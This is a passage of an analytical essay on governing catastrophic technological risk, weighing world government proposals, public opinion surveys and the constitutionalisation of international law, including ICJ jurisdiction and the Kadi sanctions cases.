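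Bostrom treats the second step as unproven. He calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He does not conclude that the world should adopt surveillance and global governance, because his argument largely leaves out their drawbacks. His reasoning also does not favour democracy, since he notes that one dominant superpower could, in theory, supply the necessary control.

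He is more confident that waiting for proof could leave the world no time to build an institution. Governments failed for decades to remove the nuclear danger, even though all sides accepted that it was real, and a biological discovery might become a threat within days.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković disputes the idea that we can't recognize catastrophic technologies, or "black balls", before we invent them. He thinks researchers could map possible technologies and identify the black balls in advance. Governments could then regulate a few lines of research and leave the rest of life alone. But an attacker could also use a detailed map to find dangerous technologies, so somebody would have to decide who could read it.

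Ćirković also warns that repression can create people who want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel, which is weak evidence of how common such people are. But if universal surveillance doubled the number of attackers in the calculation above to 16,000, police would have to halve the share they fail to stop just to keep the number of destroyed cities the same.

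### Is a world state inevitable?

Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state was inevitable, even without a new invention, and guessed that it would take 100 to 200 years. He starts from the premise that people and nations want others to recognise them as equals. Without a higher authority, strong states can deny that recognition to weaker ones, and the weaker ones resist. Better weapons make these conflicts more destructive, so states accept more limits on violence. They first recognise each other's independence, then give up war as a way of settling disputes, and later defend one another against aggressors. Wendt thinks each of these arrangements is unstable because a powerful state can still abandon it, and that only a common authority over organised violence would end the struggle for recognition.

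The desire for recognition has often led peoples to separate rather than unite. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonies and parts of larger states wanted governments of their own. Wendt can answer that nations need recognition before they will unite as equals, and that a world state could leave their cultures and even their armies in place. But then both unification and separation would count in favour of his theory, which makes it hard to test. And if he is right about the date, the world state will form too late to manage any technology that becomes dangerous this century.

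### Tyranny without an exit

Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a world government could become a "soulless despotism". He thought laws lost force as a government extended its reach, so a universal monarchy would first crush freedom and then collapse into anarchy. He still accepted a world republic as the right idea in theory, but settled for a voluntary league because states would not give up their sovereignty. Habermas later replied that a world republic and a voluntary league were not the only choices.

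The economist Bryan Caplan restated this fear in a 2008 essay on totalitarianism. He observed that totalitarian regimes have usually softened when a dictator died or when their leaders saw that freer countries were doing better. A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours, and new technology might help it control dissent and manage the succession. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of such a government arising within the next thousand years and then lasting at least another thousand, though his reasons do not depend on that number.

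Bostrom accepts much of this. He writes that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that if a harmful ideology captured it, people might never get to try an alternative.

Suppose, for illustration, that a world government would cut the chance of a technological catastrophe over the next century from 10% to 4% but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 6%. Because it would remove six percentage points of one risk and add five of the other, it would be worthwhile only if permanent tyranny were less than 1.2 times as bad as the catastrophe. People could recover from the devastation Bostrom defines, but not from a tyranny that never ended. So the case for a world government is much stronger if the catastrophe is extinction than if it is the death of 15% of humanity.

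The usual reply is to limit the government's powers. It could control plutonium and dangerous pathogens, for instance, while countries kept their own schools, courts and taxes. The political theorist Daniel Deudney goes further and would avoid creating a powerful central authority at all. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, describe his proposal as a limited union for mutual restraint, concerned only with the most dangerous threats to security. Its members would hold one another in check instead of handing their weapons to a central authority.

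Baruch's plan included a similar safeguard. The Authority would have spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so that no country could gain control of them all by seizing those on its own soil. Deudney's historical model is the early United States, where the states kept their militias and the federal army was small. That union restrained its members for decades, but it ended in civil war when some of them tried to leave.

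Leaving is a problem under any version of world government. Einstein himself found refuge from Nazi Germany in the United States, and a refugee from a world government would have nowhere to go. Under a limited union, people could still seek asylum in another country. But the union could not let a state leave to build the forbidden weapon, or it would have the same weakness as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left. Limits on the government's powers can protect people from much of its interference, but it would still need force against a state that refuses inspection.

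### Would one authority make worse decisions?

Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, argues that global institutions would be bad at dealing with catastrophic threats even if they remained benign. Experts in a single body tend to adopt each other's assumptions, while separate groups are more likely to find an error or a new solution. He gives a numerical example. If ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is

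1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Having many independent teams works well for research on vaccines or safety methods, where one success can help everybody. For dangerous experiments, more teams make a disaster more likely. If ten independent laboratories each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is about 65%. It would therefore be sensible to let many teams look for protection while a common authority controls the few activities that could kill people everywhere.

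Lerner's examples of groupthink also come mostly from national bodies. The US Central Intelligence Agency largely failed to foresee the Soviet collapse, and NASA engineers overlooked a flaw shared by the space shuttle *Challenger*'s primary and backup seals, which both failed in cold weather. National agencies are prone to groupthink too, although a world agency would have fewer outside rivals to correct it.

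His case for decentralisation draws on the American states, which can try different policies and learn from the results. They do so under a federal government that forbids them to fight each other. The comparison supports local experiments in most fields but does not show that every member should be free to experiment with weapons.

The objection about accountability is harder to answer. Lerner asks who would vote in a world democracy, how anyone would count the votes and how citizens would remove officials who claimed to be saving humanity. Einstein's directly elected assembly is one answer, but large countries would dominate it if seats were based on population, and equal votes for each state would give a citizen of Iceland thousands of times the influence of a citizen of India. Lerner prefers national governments, and cites the Manhattan Project as proof of what politically accountable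 leaders can achieve. The example is awkward because most of Congress did not know what the project was for, Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president, and the people of other countries had no say.

### Could it happen?

Lerner's most practical objection is that governments will not agree. Global dangers affect countries unequally, and a country that expects to lead in AI or nanotechnology has much to gain from continuing. Supporters reply that disasters change what is politically possible, noting that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. But if people will create a world government only after a catastrophe, it cannot prevent that catastrophe, which is what Hughes wanted it to do.

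Public opinion may be less of an obstacle than politicians assume. Between 2017 and 2021, Ghassim and Pauli surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States, using online panels that matched each country's population by characteristics such as age, sex and region. They randomly divided respondents into groups and asked each about a different version of world government. One group read only the words "world government". Others read that people would be represented through free and fair elections or other ways to take part, or that the government would have "the right and the power to deal with global issues" while countries kept control of everything else. Respondents chose one of six answers from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

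| Version of world government | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues such as climate, poverty and peace | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to climate, poverty and peace | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to COVID-19 and similar issues | 72% | 74% |

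People were randomly assigned a version to read, so the differences are good evidence that the wording changed their answers. With countries weighted equally, describing the global government as democratic raised support by 19 percentage points and describing its powers as limited raised it by 18, but doing both raised it by only 21. Perhaps either description was enough to reassure most of the people who could be persuaded. The COVID-19 versions are harder to compare with the rest because only the ten countries in the 2021 round received them.

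The population-weighted figures depend heavily on China and India, which have about two-thirds of the combined population of the 17 countries but supplied only about 2,300 respondents. Online panels also miss people without internet access, and India had many such people in 2019.

Support was generally higher in poorer, weaker, less free and more populous countries. These countries often have less influence over existing institutions, so their citizens may expect to gain from a new one. The surveys did not ask whether people would accept higher taxes, cameras in their laboratories or military action against their own country, which most people have probably never considered. In a separate survey of Brazil, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States, Ghassim found that most respondents had never thought about global democracy, according to Democracy Without Borders. Clear majorities in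 all five countries still supported a world parliament and government once he described them.

That result makes American opinion hard to interpret, because the 17-country study found the opposite in the United States, the only country where no version of world government won a majority. There, 31% of respondents skipped the question, compared with 1% or less in almost every other country. In 1946 the American government offered to put its most powerful weapon under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. A similar offer today would need support from the United States, where voters may be the least willing to make it.

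## What constitutionalised international law means

Supporters of constitutionalised international law want higher rules that bind all states, including those that object, without a world government to impose them. They disagree about whether such rules already exist, partly because they mean different things by "constitution".

### A description, a programme and a way of reading

Some lawyers use "constitutionalised international law" to describe features international law already has that most people associate with constitutions, such as rules that outrank treaties. Others mean a programme of reform, for example through new courts or a more representative Security Council. Lawyers can also read the existing law as if it were the basic law of a world community, and interpret it more broadly than they would an ordinary bargain between governments.

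Suppose a country opens a laboratory that makes flu viruses more dangerous. A lawyer describing existing law would ask which rules would still bind the country if it left a treaty. A reformer might propose a court with the power to close the laboratory. Someone who reads the UN Charter as a constitution would start with the Security Council's power to act against any "threat to the peace". Habermas explains in *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law Still Have a Chance?* that the UN at first dealt only with conflicts between states, but later applied such phrases to civil wars and gross abuses of human rights. In 2014 the Council applied "threat to the peace" to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Reading the Charter as a constitution would make it easier to apply the phrase to the laboratory too.

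*Compensatory Constitutionalism* (2006), by the German legal scholar Anne Peters, distinguishes three terms. It defines a constitution as the set of a community's most fundamental legal rules, which normally outrank its ordinary law. A constitution need not be a single document or belong to a state. Constitutionalisation is the gradual emergence of such rules within a legal order, so it comes in degrees. Constitutionalism is the academic and political outlook of people who look for constitutional principles in international law and argue for more of them.

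On these definitions, international law can be partly constitutionalised without having what most people would call a constitution. But constitutionalism combines description with advocacy, and writers can easily slip from one to the other. Diggelmann and Altwicker (2008), in *Is There Something Like a Constitution of International Law?*, recall that the idea had seemed extravagant fifteen years earlier, but lawyers now wrote of "the international constitution" without quotation marks, and they ask what people outside the profession would make of this. They suggest treating the debate as an attempt to change the international world by changing how people understand it.

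Habermas (2005), in *A Political Constitution for the Pluralist World Society?*, describes how this could work. Political leaders write a new principle into law, governments at first honour it only in words, and officials and citizens gradually come to believe in it as they put it into practice. The theory is hopeful and similar to Finnemore and Sikkink's account of how norms become habits. But governments can also abandon a norm, as Finland did when it left the landmine treaty.

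### The features that exist already

The clearest rule ranking one treaty above others is Article 103 of the UN Charter, which says that a member's obligations under the Charter prevail when they conflict with those under another international agreement. Giegerich's *The Is and the Ought of International Constitutionalism* reports that lawyers widely agree this priority extends to the Security Council's binding decisions. In 1992 Libya claimed a right under an aviation treaty to try two of its own citizens for the Lockerbie airliner bombing, but the Council had ordered it to hand them over, and the ICJ refused to protect Libya from the order while the case continued. In 2007 Britain's highest court held that a Council resolution on Iraq overrode a detainee's right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed four years later, because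 it did not read the resolution as requiring anyone's detention.

If the UN Security Council ordered a country to stop a dangerous experiment, Article 103 of the UN Charter would prevent the country from using a trade treaty to justify refusing. But Article 103 only ranks existing obligations. The Council would first have to issue the order, and any of its five permanent members could veto it.

Peremptory norms have a more drastic effect, since a treaty that conflicts with one is void. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines such a norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as a norm "from which no derogation is permitted". Only a later norm of the same kind can change it. Under Article 64, if a new peremptory norm emerges, any existing treaty that conflicts with it becomes void from then on.

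Giegerich points out that nobody knows exactly which norms are peremptory. The convention sends such disputes to the ICJ, but many states have made reservations to that article. In 2022 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, offered an incomplete list of eight, none of which forbids developing a dangerous technology. They are the bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid, along with the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination.

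Unlike ordinary custom, a new peremptory norm would bind even a state that had always objected to it. According to the International Law Commission, such a norm needs acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states, but not by all of them. In principle, then, most of the world could outlaw a technology over the objections of one country that was developing it. But a majority without the leading developers might not count as representative, and somebody would still have to enforce the ban.

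Some duties are owed to all states. Normally only an injured state can complain about a breach of international law, but in 1970 the ICJ recognised duties to the international community as a whole, giving the bans on aggression and genocide as examples. The Gambia relied on this idea when it sued Myanmar in 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya, and in 2022 the court agreed that The Gambia could bring the case without being a victim. In a 2025 opinion, the court put the duty to prevent serious harm to the climate in the same class. Duties owed to all states are therefore the existing feature of constitutionalised international law closest to technological risk.

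However, a state with the right to complain may still not get a ruling, because the court can only judge states that have consented. The Gambia could sue Myanmar because both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention. In 1995 the judges accepted that self-determination was a duty owed to all, but they declined to rule on Portugal's case about East Timor because they would have had to judge Indonesia, which had not consented.

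International law now also applies to individuals. Classical international law treated a state's conduct as morally indifferent and gave its officials immunity. Habermas says that system began to end with the Nuremberg and Tokyo trials, where judges convicted German and Japanese leaders of war crimes, crimes against humanity and preparing a war of aggression. The Security Council later set up tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and a permanent International Criminal Court followed in 2002, though the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. A 2017 amendment to the court's statute makes using biological weapons a war crime for states that accept the amendment, but the court has no jurisdiction over people who develop a technology recklessly.

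Individuals have gained rights as well as liabilities under international law, and in some countries they can petition UN committees about their own governments. Giegerich argues that this does not make them citizens of a world community, because they benefit from international law but have no part in making it, and the UN has no equivalent of the directly elected European Parliament.

Bardo Fassbender, another German lawyer, makes the boldest descriptive claim, that the UN Charter is already a constitution. *The United Nations Charter as Constitution of the International Community* (1998) compares the Charter with an ideal type, meaning a list of features that actual constitutions have to varying degrees. The Charter had a founding moment, in San Francisco in 1945. It establishes permanent organs and rules for membership, outranks other agreements, and has no end date or withdrawal clause.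 Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was leaving, but when it returned the next year the UN treated it largely as if it had never left. Fassbender also complains, in a phrase Giegerich quotes, about "the fog of indistinct constitutional rhetoric".

Fassbender's comparison shows that the Charter is an unusual treaty, but it is less clear that its resemblance to a constitution changes anyone's obligations. The founding conference accepted that a member might leave in exceptional circumstances, and nobody would have forced Indonesia to stay.

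### How far the Charter gets

Giegerich has a better test, because he asks what a constitution is for. In a descriptive sense, any body of rules that regulates political authority is a constitution, and the Charter easily qualifies, since it gives the Security Council powers over the whole world. In a normative sense, a constitution must also make power legitimate and hold it to account. A federal constitution, the only kind he can imagine for the world, must also ensure that its member states meet certain minimum standards themselves.

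His first concern about legitimacy is who makes the decisions. The Security Council's 15 members are less than 8% of the UN's membership, and about two-thirds of the world's people have no seat at any given time. By his count, European countries hold six seats, three of them permanent, while Africa has three, none permanent. Good results might make up for this, but the veto often prevents the Council from achieving any. The UN is also too remote for most people to regard it as their government.

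The Council has occasionally tried to be more effective by making general rules. Its 2004 order to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists is the closest thing to worldwide legislation on dangerous technology. Giegerich accepts it as lawful because the danger was urgent and almost every state supported it. But he denies that the Council has a general power to legislate, and expects that many states would disobey if it claimed one. An order on AI or engineered viruses might meet his conditions after a disaster, but it would come too late to prevent that disaster.

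Accountability is weak because nobody can sue the UN in the ICJ, even though the Council must respect the Charter. The judges can examine a Council decision only if a UN body asks for an advisory opinion or the issue comes up in a case between two states. Wider review would risk courts in different regions reaching different conclusions about an order meant to apply everywhere.

The last of his tests, supervision of the members, matters most for technologies where one careless country can undo everyone else's work. The League of Nations required new members to be "fully self-governing". The UN sought universal membership, and does not require members to be democratic, to follow the rule of law or to have a working nuclear inspectorate. Members promise to respect human rights, but the Charter contains no effective procedure for holding them to it. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights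 can only cooperate and persuade, much as campaigners do.

Giegerich therefore concludes that the Charter meets none of the criteria and is, at most, a constitution in the making. He wrote in 2009, but his objections to the Council's composition and veto still apply. Diggelmann and Altwicker reach a similar conclusion from wider evidence, finding contrary evidence for every apparent sign of constitutionalisation. For example, some saw NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo as a defence of universal rights, but nobody intervened in Chechnya. They add that a growing number of international rules does not amount to a constitution unless the rules form a system.

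### Habermas's constitution without a state

Habermas gives the most developed account of what fully constitutional international law would look like. He starts by distinguishing a state from a constitution, which Kant had conflated when he feared that a world republic would turn despotic. A state is an organisation with the means to carry out political decisions, such as tax offices and police. A constitution is a set of rights and rules that free and equal members grant one another. The two became joined in the history of nations, but they can exist separately.

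Constitutional order also developed in a different sequence within countries than between them. Kings and their armies ruled countries before constitutions limited their power, whereas the international community began with formally equal members and no power above them. International law therefore has no world ruler to restrain, but it lacks enough common power to carry out a few shared decisions.

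Habermas also thinks Kant relied on a bad analogy. Kant compared states to individuals without a government, who set one up to escape fear and violence. Unlike those individuals, the citizens of a decent state already have rights, which they could lose if a world government took over the state that protects them. The constitution Habermas proposes would divide and limit existing powers, as early liberal constitutions did, without founding a new sovereign.

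His model has three levels. The examples in the last column apply it to technology, about which he says little.

| Level | Who acts | What they deal with | Who enforces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supranational | A reformed UN | Peace and human rights only | Member states, using forces they keep | An attack with an engineered virus |
| Transnational | A few large powers, including continental unions | Economic, energy and environmental policy | Those powers, each in its own territory | The pace of frontier AI development |
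| National | States and their parliaments | Their own laws, and a democratic mandate for what they agree abroad | Their own courts and police | Licensing a laboratory |

The world organisation would have to protect peace and human rights effectively and without favouritism. It could not expand its own powers and would have no army. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members are supposed to make forces available to the Security Council, but they have never done so, and the Council has had to ask or authorise governments to act for it. Habermas would like the larger members to keep units ready. He points to the European Union as evidence that states will obey higher law even while they hold all the weapons.

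At the middle level, large powers would bargain in permanent conferences. They would form changing coalitions, check one another and make binding compromises, but they could not go to war. Small countries would have to combine into regional unions to take part. When Habermas wrote, only the United States had both a mandate to negotiate for a large territory and the power to carry out its agreements. China now has the power, though not the democratic mandate he had in mind.

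He limits the top level to peace and human rights because people everywhere already agree on them to some extent. People react with outrage to mass murder and wars of aggression, and he considers this shared reaction strong enough to support a world organisation with only those two tasks, but not one that decides who pays for what. Such decisions need parliaments and elections, which so far only states have provided with much success. He finds Slaughter's suggestion that officials in networks should consider the interests of all peoples inadequate, because somebody still has to decide what those interests are, and the strongest countries will usually do it.

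### Where technological risk would fall

Habermas sorts cross-border problems into technical and political ones. Technical problems, such as telecommunications, disaster prevention and the containment of epidemics, mainly need coordination. Information exchange, training and agreed procedures are enough to handle them. Political problems, such as energy and financial policy, raise questions of fair distribution and need something closer to legislation.

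An early warning about a reactor accident fits the technical category well. Epidemics fit it less well than he supposed, because a problem can stop being technical when its solution creates winners and losers. Governments spent more than three years negotiating the World Health Organization's 2025 pandemic agreement, partly because poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of the vaccines made from virus samples they supplied. Governments left that question to a later annex.

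The world organisation would deal with the use of a technology as a weapon, and Habermas counts the secret acquisition of weapons of mass destruction among the threats to international security. But a company that trains a dangerous AI model has not attacked anyone. Slowing the company down would reduce some countries' profits and military advantage, so the decision would fall to the middle level, where the large powers bargain and no majority could outvote the United States or China. Even if Habermas's constitution were fully implemented, slowing dangerous AI work would still depend on a negotiated agreement between the countries competing to develop AI.

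Widening the definition of peace could move reckless development to the top level, and the constitutional reading of "threat to the peace" already tends towards a wider definition. But Habermas's case for the top level rests on a moral reaction that people already share, such as the one almost everyone has to a massacre. Experts disagree about which training runs are reckless. Giegerich thinks Habermas underestimates how deeply enforcing even human rights from above would intrude on national politics. Britain and Poland insisted on special terms before accepting the European Union's charter of rights, and a world body with authority over research would intrude much further.

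### Making up for what national constitutions lose

Peters gives a reason to want constitutional rules beyond the state, even if the obstacles are large. National constitutions were supposed to regulate all the public power that affected a country's people, but globalisation means they no longer do. Governments have handed tasks to international organisations, where parliaments and national courts have less control, while foreign governments and private companies make decisions with large effects at home. If people still want limits on power, protection of their rights and a say in decisions, international law has to provide some of what national constitutions no longer can. Peters calls this compensatory constitutionalism.

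The argument does not require a world state, because each level only has to supply what the others lack. It also appeals to people who have no interest in world government but want the guarantees in their own constitution to hold. Giegerich accepts the argument. He finds no world constitution in the normative sense, but concludes that there ought to be one to offset what national constitutions are losing.

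Constitutionalised international law works best for powers that governments have given away. If the Security Council freezes a person's bank account, that person loses a protection that a national court would normally provide, and an international review of the decision would restore it. Technological dangers usually don't arise from such transfers of power. Sweden never had any authority over the reactor at Chernobyl to give away. International rules would therefore have given Swedish farmers a new protection, and a Soviet government asked to accept those rules could not have seen them as fair compensation for powers Sweden had lost.

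International bodies may take decisions away from parliaments in the name of making up for lost democracy, and so add to the loss. Peters replies that governance beyond the state is already happening, so leaving it without constitutional limits would not return power to parliaments. That seems right about existing bodies, but it is a weaker argument for creating a new one.

### Do states comply only when it suits them?

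The American lawyers Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner doubt that higher law can do any of this. *The Limits of International Law* (2005) attributes states' apparent obedience to self-interest. States may want the same thing or need a common standard. They may cooperate because each expects to deal with the other again, or a strong state may coerce a weak one. On this view, calling a rule constitutional gives a government no further reason to follow it. A state in the two-state race would hold back when the danger, x, was high enough and race when it was not.

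Supporters often reply with Louis Henkin's observation, quoted by Giegerich, that almost all nations keep almost all their international obligations almost all the time. Goldsmith and Posner can accept this, since most rules require little of states. Goldsmith himself later helped supply a better answer in a 2009 article with Daryl Levinson, which argued that national constitutions have much the same enforcement problem. No higher police force makes a president obey a supreme court, yet presidents usually do. If self-interest and habit can sustain constitutional law inside a country, the lack of a world police force does not by itself rule it out between countries.

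The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval. Diggelmann and Altwicker consider the episode destructive to the international order. Habermas agrees that the war was illegal but thinks the UN gained authority because the Council refused to approve the invasion either before or after. Both views can be right, since the law kept its standing but did not stop the invasion. With a technology that could kill millions of people, stopping an illegal act matters much more than correctly condemning it.

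Habermas also offers a self-interested reason for a leading power to bind itself. Such a power may do better to bring rising rivals into a common legal order while it is still ahead than to threaten them later. This would apply to the United States if its lead in AI were likely to shrink, though a government confident of staying ahead would have no such reason.

### One hierarchy or several?

In *Beyond Constitutionalism* (2010), the German legal scholar Nico Krisch accepts that law beyond the state is growing but argues for pluralism, in which several legal orders overlap and none has final authority. He thinks people disagree too deeply about which community should decide, and that a fixed hierarchy would settle the question in favour of whoever designed it. Competing orders leave room to object and adapt. In 2008, for instance, the European Union's highest court refused to let Security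 Council sanctions override basic rights.

One of his main examples is a dispute over genetically modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European delays in approving the crops, and a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled largely in their favour in 2006. European governments preferred the Cartagena Protocol, a biosafety treaty that allows countries to restrict such crops as a precaution. The panel would not apply the protocol because some WTO members, including the United States, had not joined it. Neither set of rules prevailed, and the sides lived with an untidy compromise in which European governments remained cautious and exporters kept up the pressure.

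That was tolerable because a country could largely decide for itself which crops to grow and eat. Pluralism is much less attractive when one permissive legal order can expose everyone to a danger such as an engineered virus. A developer that dislikes one set of rules can look for another, as the embryo-editing startups did. Krisch's argument still counts against putting every technology under one authority. It suggests reserving a hierarchy for the few dangers that no country can keep out, and letting legal orders compete over the rest.

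### A mindset or a set of institutions?

The Finnish legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi distrusts blueprints for a different reason. *Constitutionalism as Mindset* (2007) warns against treating the constitution as a design for institutions and ranks, because such projects suit managers, who ask how to run the system smoothly and leave its purposes to experts. He values constitutionalism as a habit of mind, in which people with power judge their decisions as if they had to justify them to everyone. People can also use its vocabulary to turn a private misfortune, such as extreme poverty, into a public wrong that somebody must answer for.

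There is good evidence that institutions fail without the right habits. Giving the Biological Weapons Convention a higher legal rank would not have stopped the Soviet Union's secret programme.

But a mindset is very hard to verify. Governments may have to decide whether to hold back their own weapons or AI models without knowing whether another country's foreign minister is sincere. Inspectors and courts matter most when people cannot trust each other's motives. Koskenniemi is more persuasive about how officials should use institutions than about whether to build them.

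### Whose constitution?

Another criticism is that calling international law a constitution would make it harder to change an order that favours powerful states. In Koskenniemi's history of the legal profession, as Habermas recounts it, liberal international lawyers in late nineteenth-century Europe saw themselves as the conscience of humanity but thought that only "civilised" states deserved equal rights. Colonial powers used law to settle claims against one another but not to regulate how they treated their colonies. Scholars in a movement called Third World Approaches to International Law think this pattern has outlasted the empires. Antony Anghie traces the idea of sovereignty to colonial encounters, and in 2004 B. S. Chimni described international institutions as an emerging global state that serves powerful countries and international business.

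The nuclear order gives critics a strong example. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has called the privileged position of the treaty's five nuclear powers "nuclear apartheid". A constitutional rule against new frontier AI developers could give the United States and China a similar privilege. Even the defence of human rights has been selective. In January 1994, the commander of UN troops in Rwanda warned that mass murder was coming. Governments hesitated after it began in April, and about 800,000 people died.

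Habermas concedes much of this but replies that decolonisation changed international law. Once former colonies had joined the UN, Western countries lost their monopoly on interpreting that law, and the new members helped to write its rules against racial discrimination. Poorer countries have often asked for higher law, because weak countries have little to gain from a world in which strong ones can refuse it. Many newly independent states supported peremptory norms when governments adopted the Vienna Convention in 1969, and France, which objected to them, cast the only vote against the convention. More recently, Vanuatu led the effort to ask the ICJ about climate change.

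The reply does not cover the veto, which writes into law the inequality these scholars complain about. It also does not explain why countries with a veto would accept a constitution without one.

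## What the move to constitutional law would require

Moving from treaties to constitutional law would take at least six changes. Each has opponents who can block it, most often the five permanent members of the Security Council, any of which can stop an amendment to the UN Charter.

| Requirement | Rule today | Change needed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supremacy | The Charter outranks other treaties, but each country decides how treaties rank in its own courts | National courts put the higher law first | National legislatures and constitutional courts |
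| Law-making that binds dissenters | Treaties need consent, and only the Security Council can give orders to states that disagree | Majority votes on agreed subjects | Any permanent member |
| Compulsory jurisdiction | States choose whether to accept the ICJ's jurisdiction | Every state must answer a case brought against it | Any permanent member |
| Execution | Governments decide whether to carry out a ruling | National judges, police and regulators apply it directly | The government that lost the case |
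| Review of the world organisation | No court can strike down a Security Council decision | A court gets that power | Any permanent member |
| Approval by the governed | Governments negotiate and ratify | Voters or their representatives take part | Governments, and voters once someone asks them |

### Whose constitution comes first

Article 103 of the UN Charter settles conflicts between treaties, but not between a treaty and a national constitution. In American courts a treaty has the same rank as an act of Congress, so a later act can override it. The Supreme Court held in 1957 that no international agreement can free the government from the limits in the US Constitution. A world law that outranked that constitution would require a constitutional amendment, which needs approval from two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states.

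In the United States, even an ordinary treaty or an amendment to the UN Charter needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. The 17 least populous states elect 34 senators and have about 7% of the country's people, although votes seldom divide by state population.

China has fewer formal hurdles. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties by majority vote, and in practice the Communist Party's leaders decide the outcome beforehand. But the Chinese constitution gives treaties no fixed rank, a 2023 law forbids treaties that conflict with the constitution, and no Chinese court can strike down a statute. China's leaders could therefore ratify a world constitution quickly and still control whether any judge applied it.

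### Outvoting a government

The General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but on most subjects they are only recommendations. The European Union offers a stronger model, in which most laws need the support of 55% of member governments, representing at least 65% of the Union's people.

Applied to the world, the same rule would require the support of 107 states with 65% of the population. A law could pass over the opposition of the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. China and India together have about 35%, so they could come close to blocking anything they both disliked. Weighting votes by wealth or computing power would suit the United States better, but a few rich countries could then always defeat rules that poorer ones supported. Governments would probably fight harder over the voting formula than over the rules themselves, because the formula determines who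 gains power.

### A court that states can avoid

At the San Francisco conference in 1945, many governments wanted the ICJ to have automatic jurisdiction over every member. The United States and the Soviet Union opposed this, and the compromise was an optional clause, under which a state may declare in advance that it accepts the court's jurisdiction. Iceland did so in February 2026, becoming the 75th state to make the declaration (Karsu 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). Those 75 states make up 39% of UN members.

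Many of the declarations commit governments to little. Penny (2026) found in *Compulsory in Name Only* that 58 of the 74 declarations in force before Iceland's had at least one substantive reservation. In May 1994, for example, Canada added a reservation excluding disputes over its fishing controls in part of the north-west Atlantic, two days before a controversial law on those controls took effect. The following March, Canadian officials boarded and seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas. Spain sued, but the court had to reject the case because of the reservation and never decided whether the seizure was lawful.

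Canada went further in August 2023, two months after Iran sued it. A state that wants to sue Canada must now give six months' written notice, while Canada can change or withdraw its declaration immediately. Canada could therefore read the notice and exclude that kind of dispute before the other state can file its case. Britain adopted a similar rule in 2017 and Latvia in 2019. Penny thinks Canada should withdraw its declaration if it is unwilling to make a meaningful one.

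Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that still has a declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. France withdrew its declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued over fallout from its nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States announced its withdrawal in 1985, during a case about its support for rebels in Nicaragua. Since 2017, Britain's declaration has excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty also agree to take part. Governments have tended to withdraw or narrow their declarations when a case touched a technology or policy they considered vital.

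Making the court's jurisdiction automatic for all states would require amending its statute, which follows the same procedure as amending the UN Charter. A more modest option is to write compulsory jurisdiction into each new treaty. But China accepted compulsory dispute settlement when it joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and it still rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

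A state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua tried this after winning in 1986, and the United States vetoed the resolution. Constitutional law would need national courts and officials to carry out such rulings without waiting for the Council or for their own government's permission.

### A judge over the Security Council

If the Security Council could close a laboratory or freeze a company's assets, the people affected would need a forum in which to challenge the order. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had no such forum at the UN. In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a Council committee listed him as an associate of Osama bin Laden. Nobody showed him the evidence, but all UN members had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so through a regulation.

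Kadi sued in the Union's courts. A lower court ruled in 2005 that it could not review the regulation, except against peremptory norms, because the UN Charter prevailed over European law. The European Court of Justice reversed that decision and explained its ruling in *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008). It reviewed only the European regulation and did not challenge the UN resolution's rank in international law. It found that the Union had violated Kadi's rights to a hearing, to judicial review and to his property. But it kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that the Union could correct its procedure before he could move the money.

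The Union listed Kadi again, relying on a short summary of reasons from the UN committee. In *Commission and Others v Kadi* (2013), the European Court of Justice held that at least one of the reasons had to be specific, supported by evidence and serious enough to justify the freeze, and it found that none met all three conditions. The UN committee had already removed Kadi from its own list in October 2012, 11 years after adding him.

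The European judgments suggest how a court could review emergency orders about technology. An order to stop an experiment or an AI training run might rest on secret intelligence, and might have to take effect before the developer could hide the work. Under the judgments, a freeze can take effect first if the reasons follow soon afterwards, and judges may examine secret evidence while the person affected sees only a summary. If the authority will not show the judges its evidence, they decide without it.

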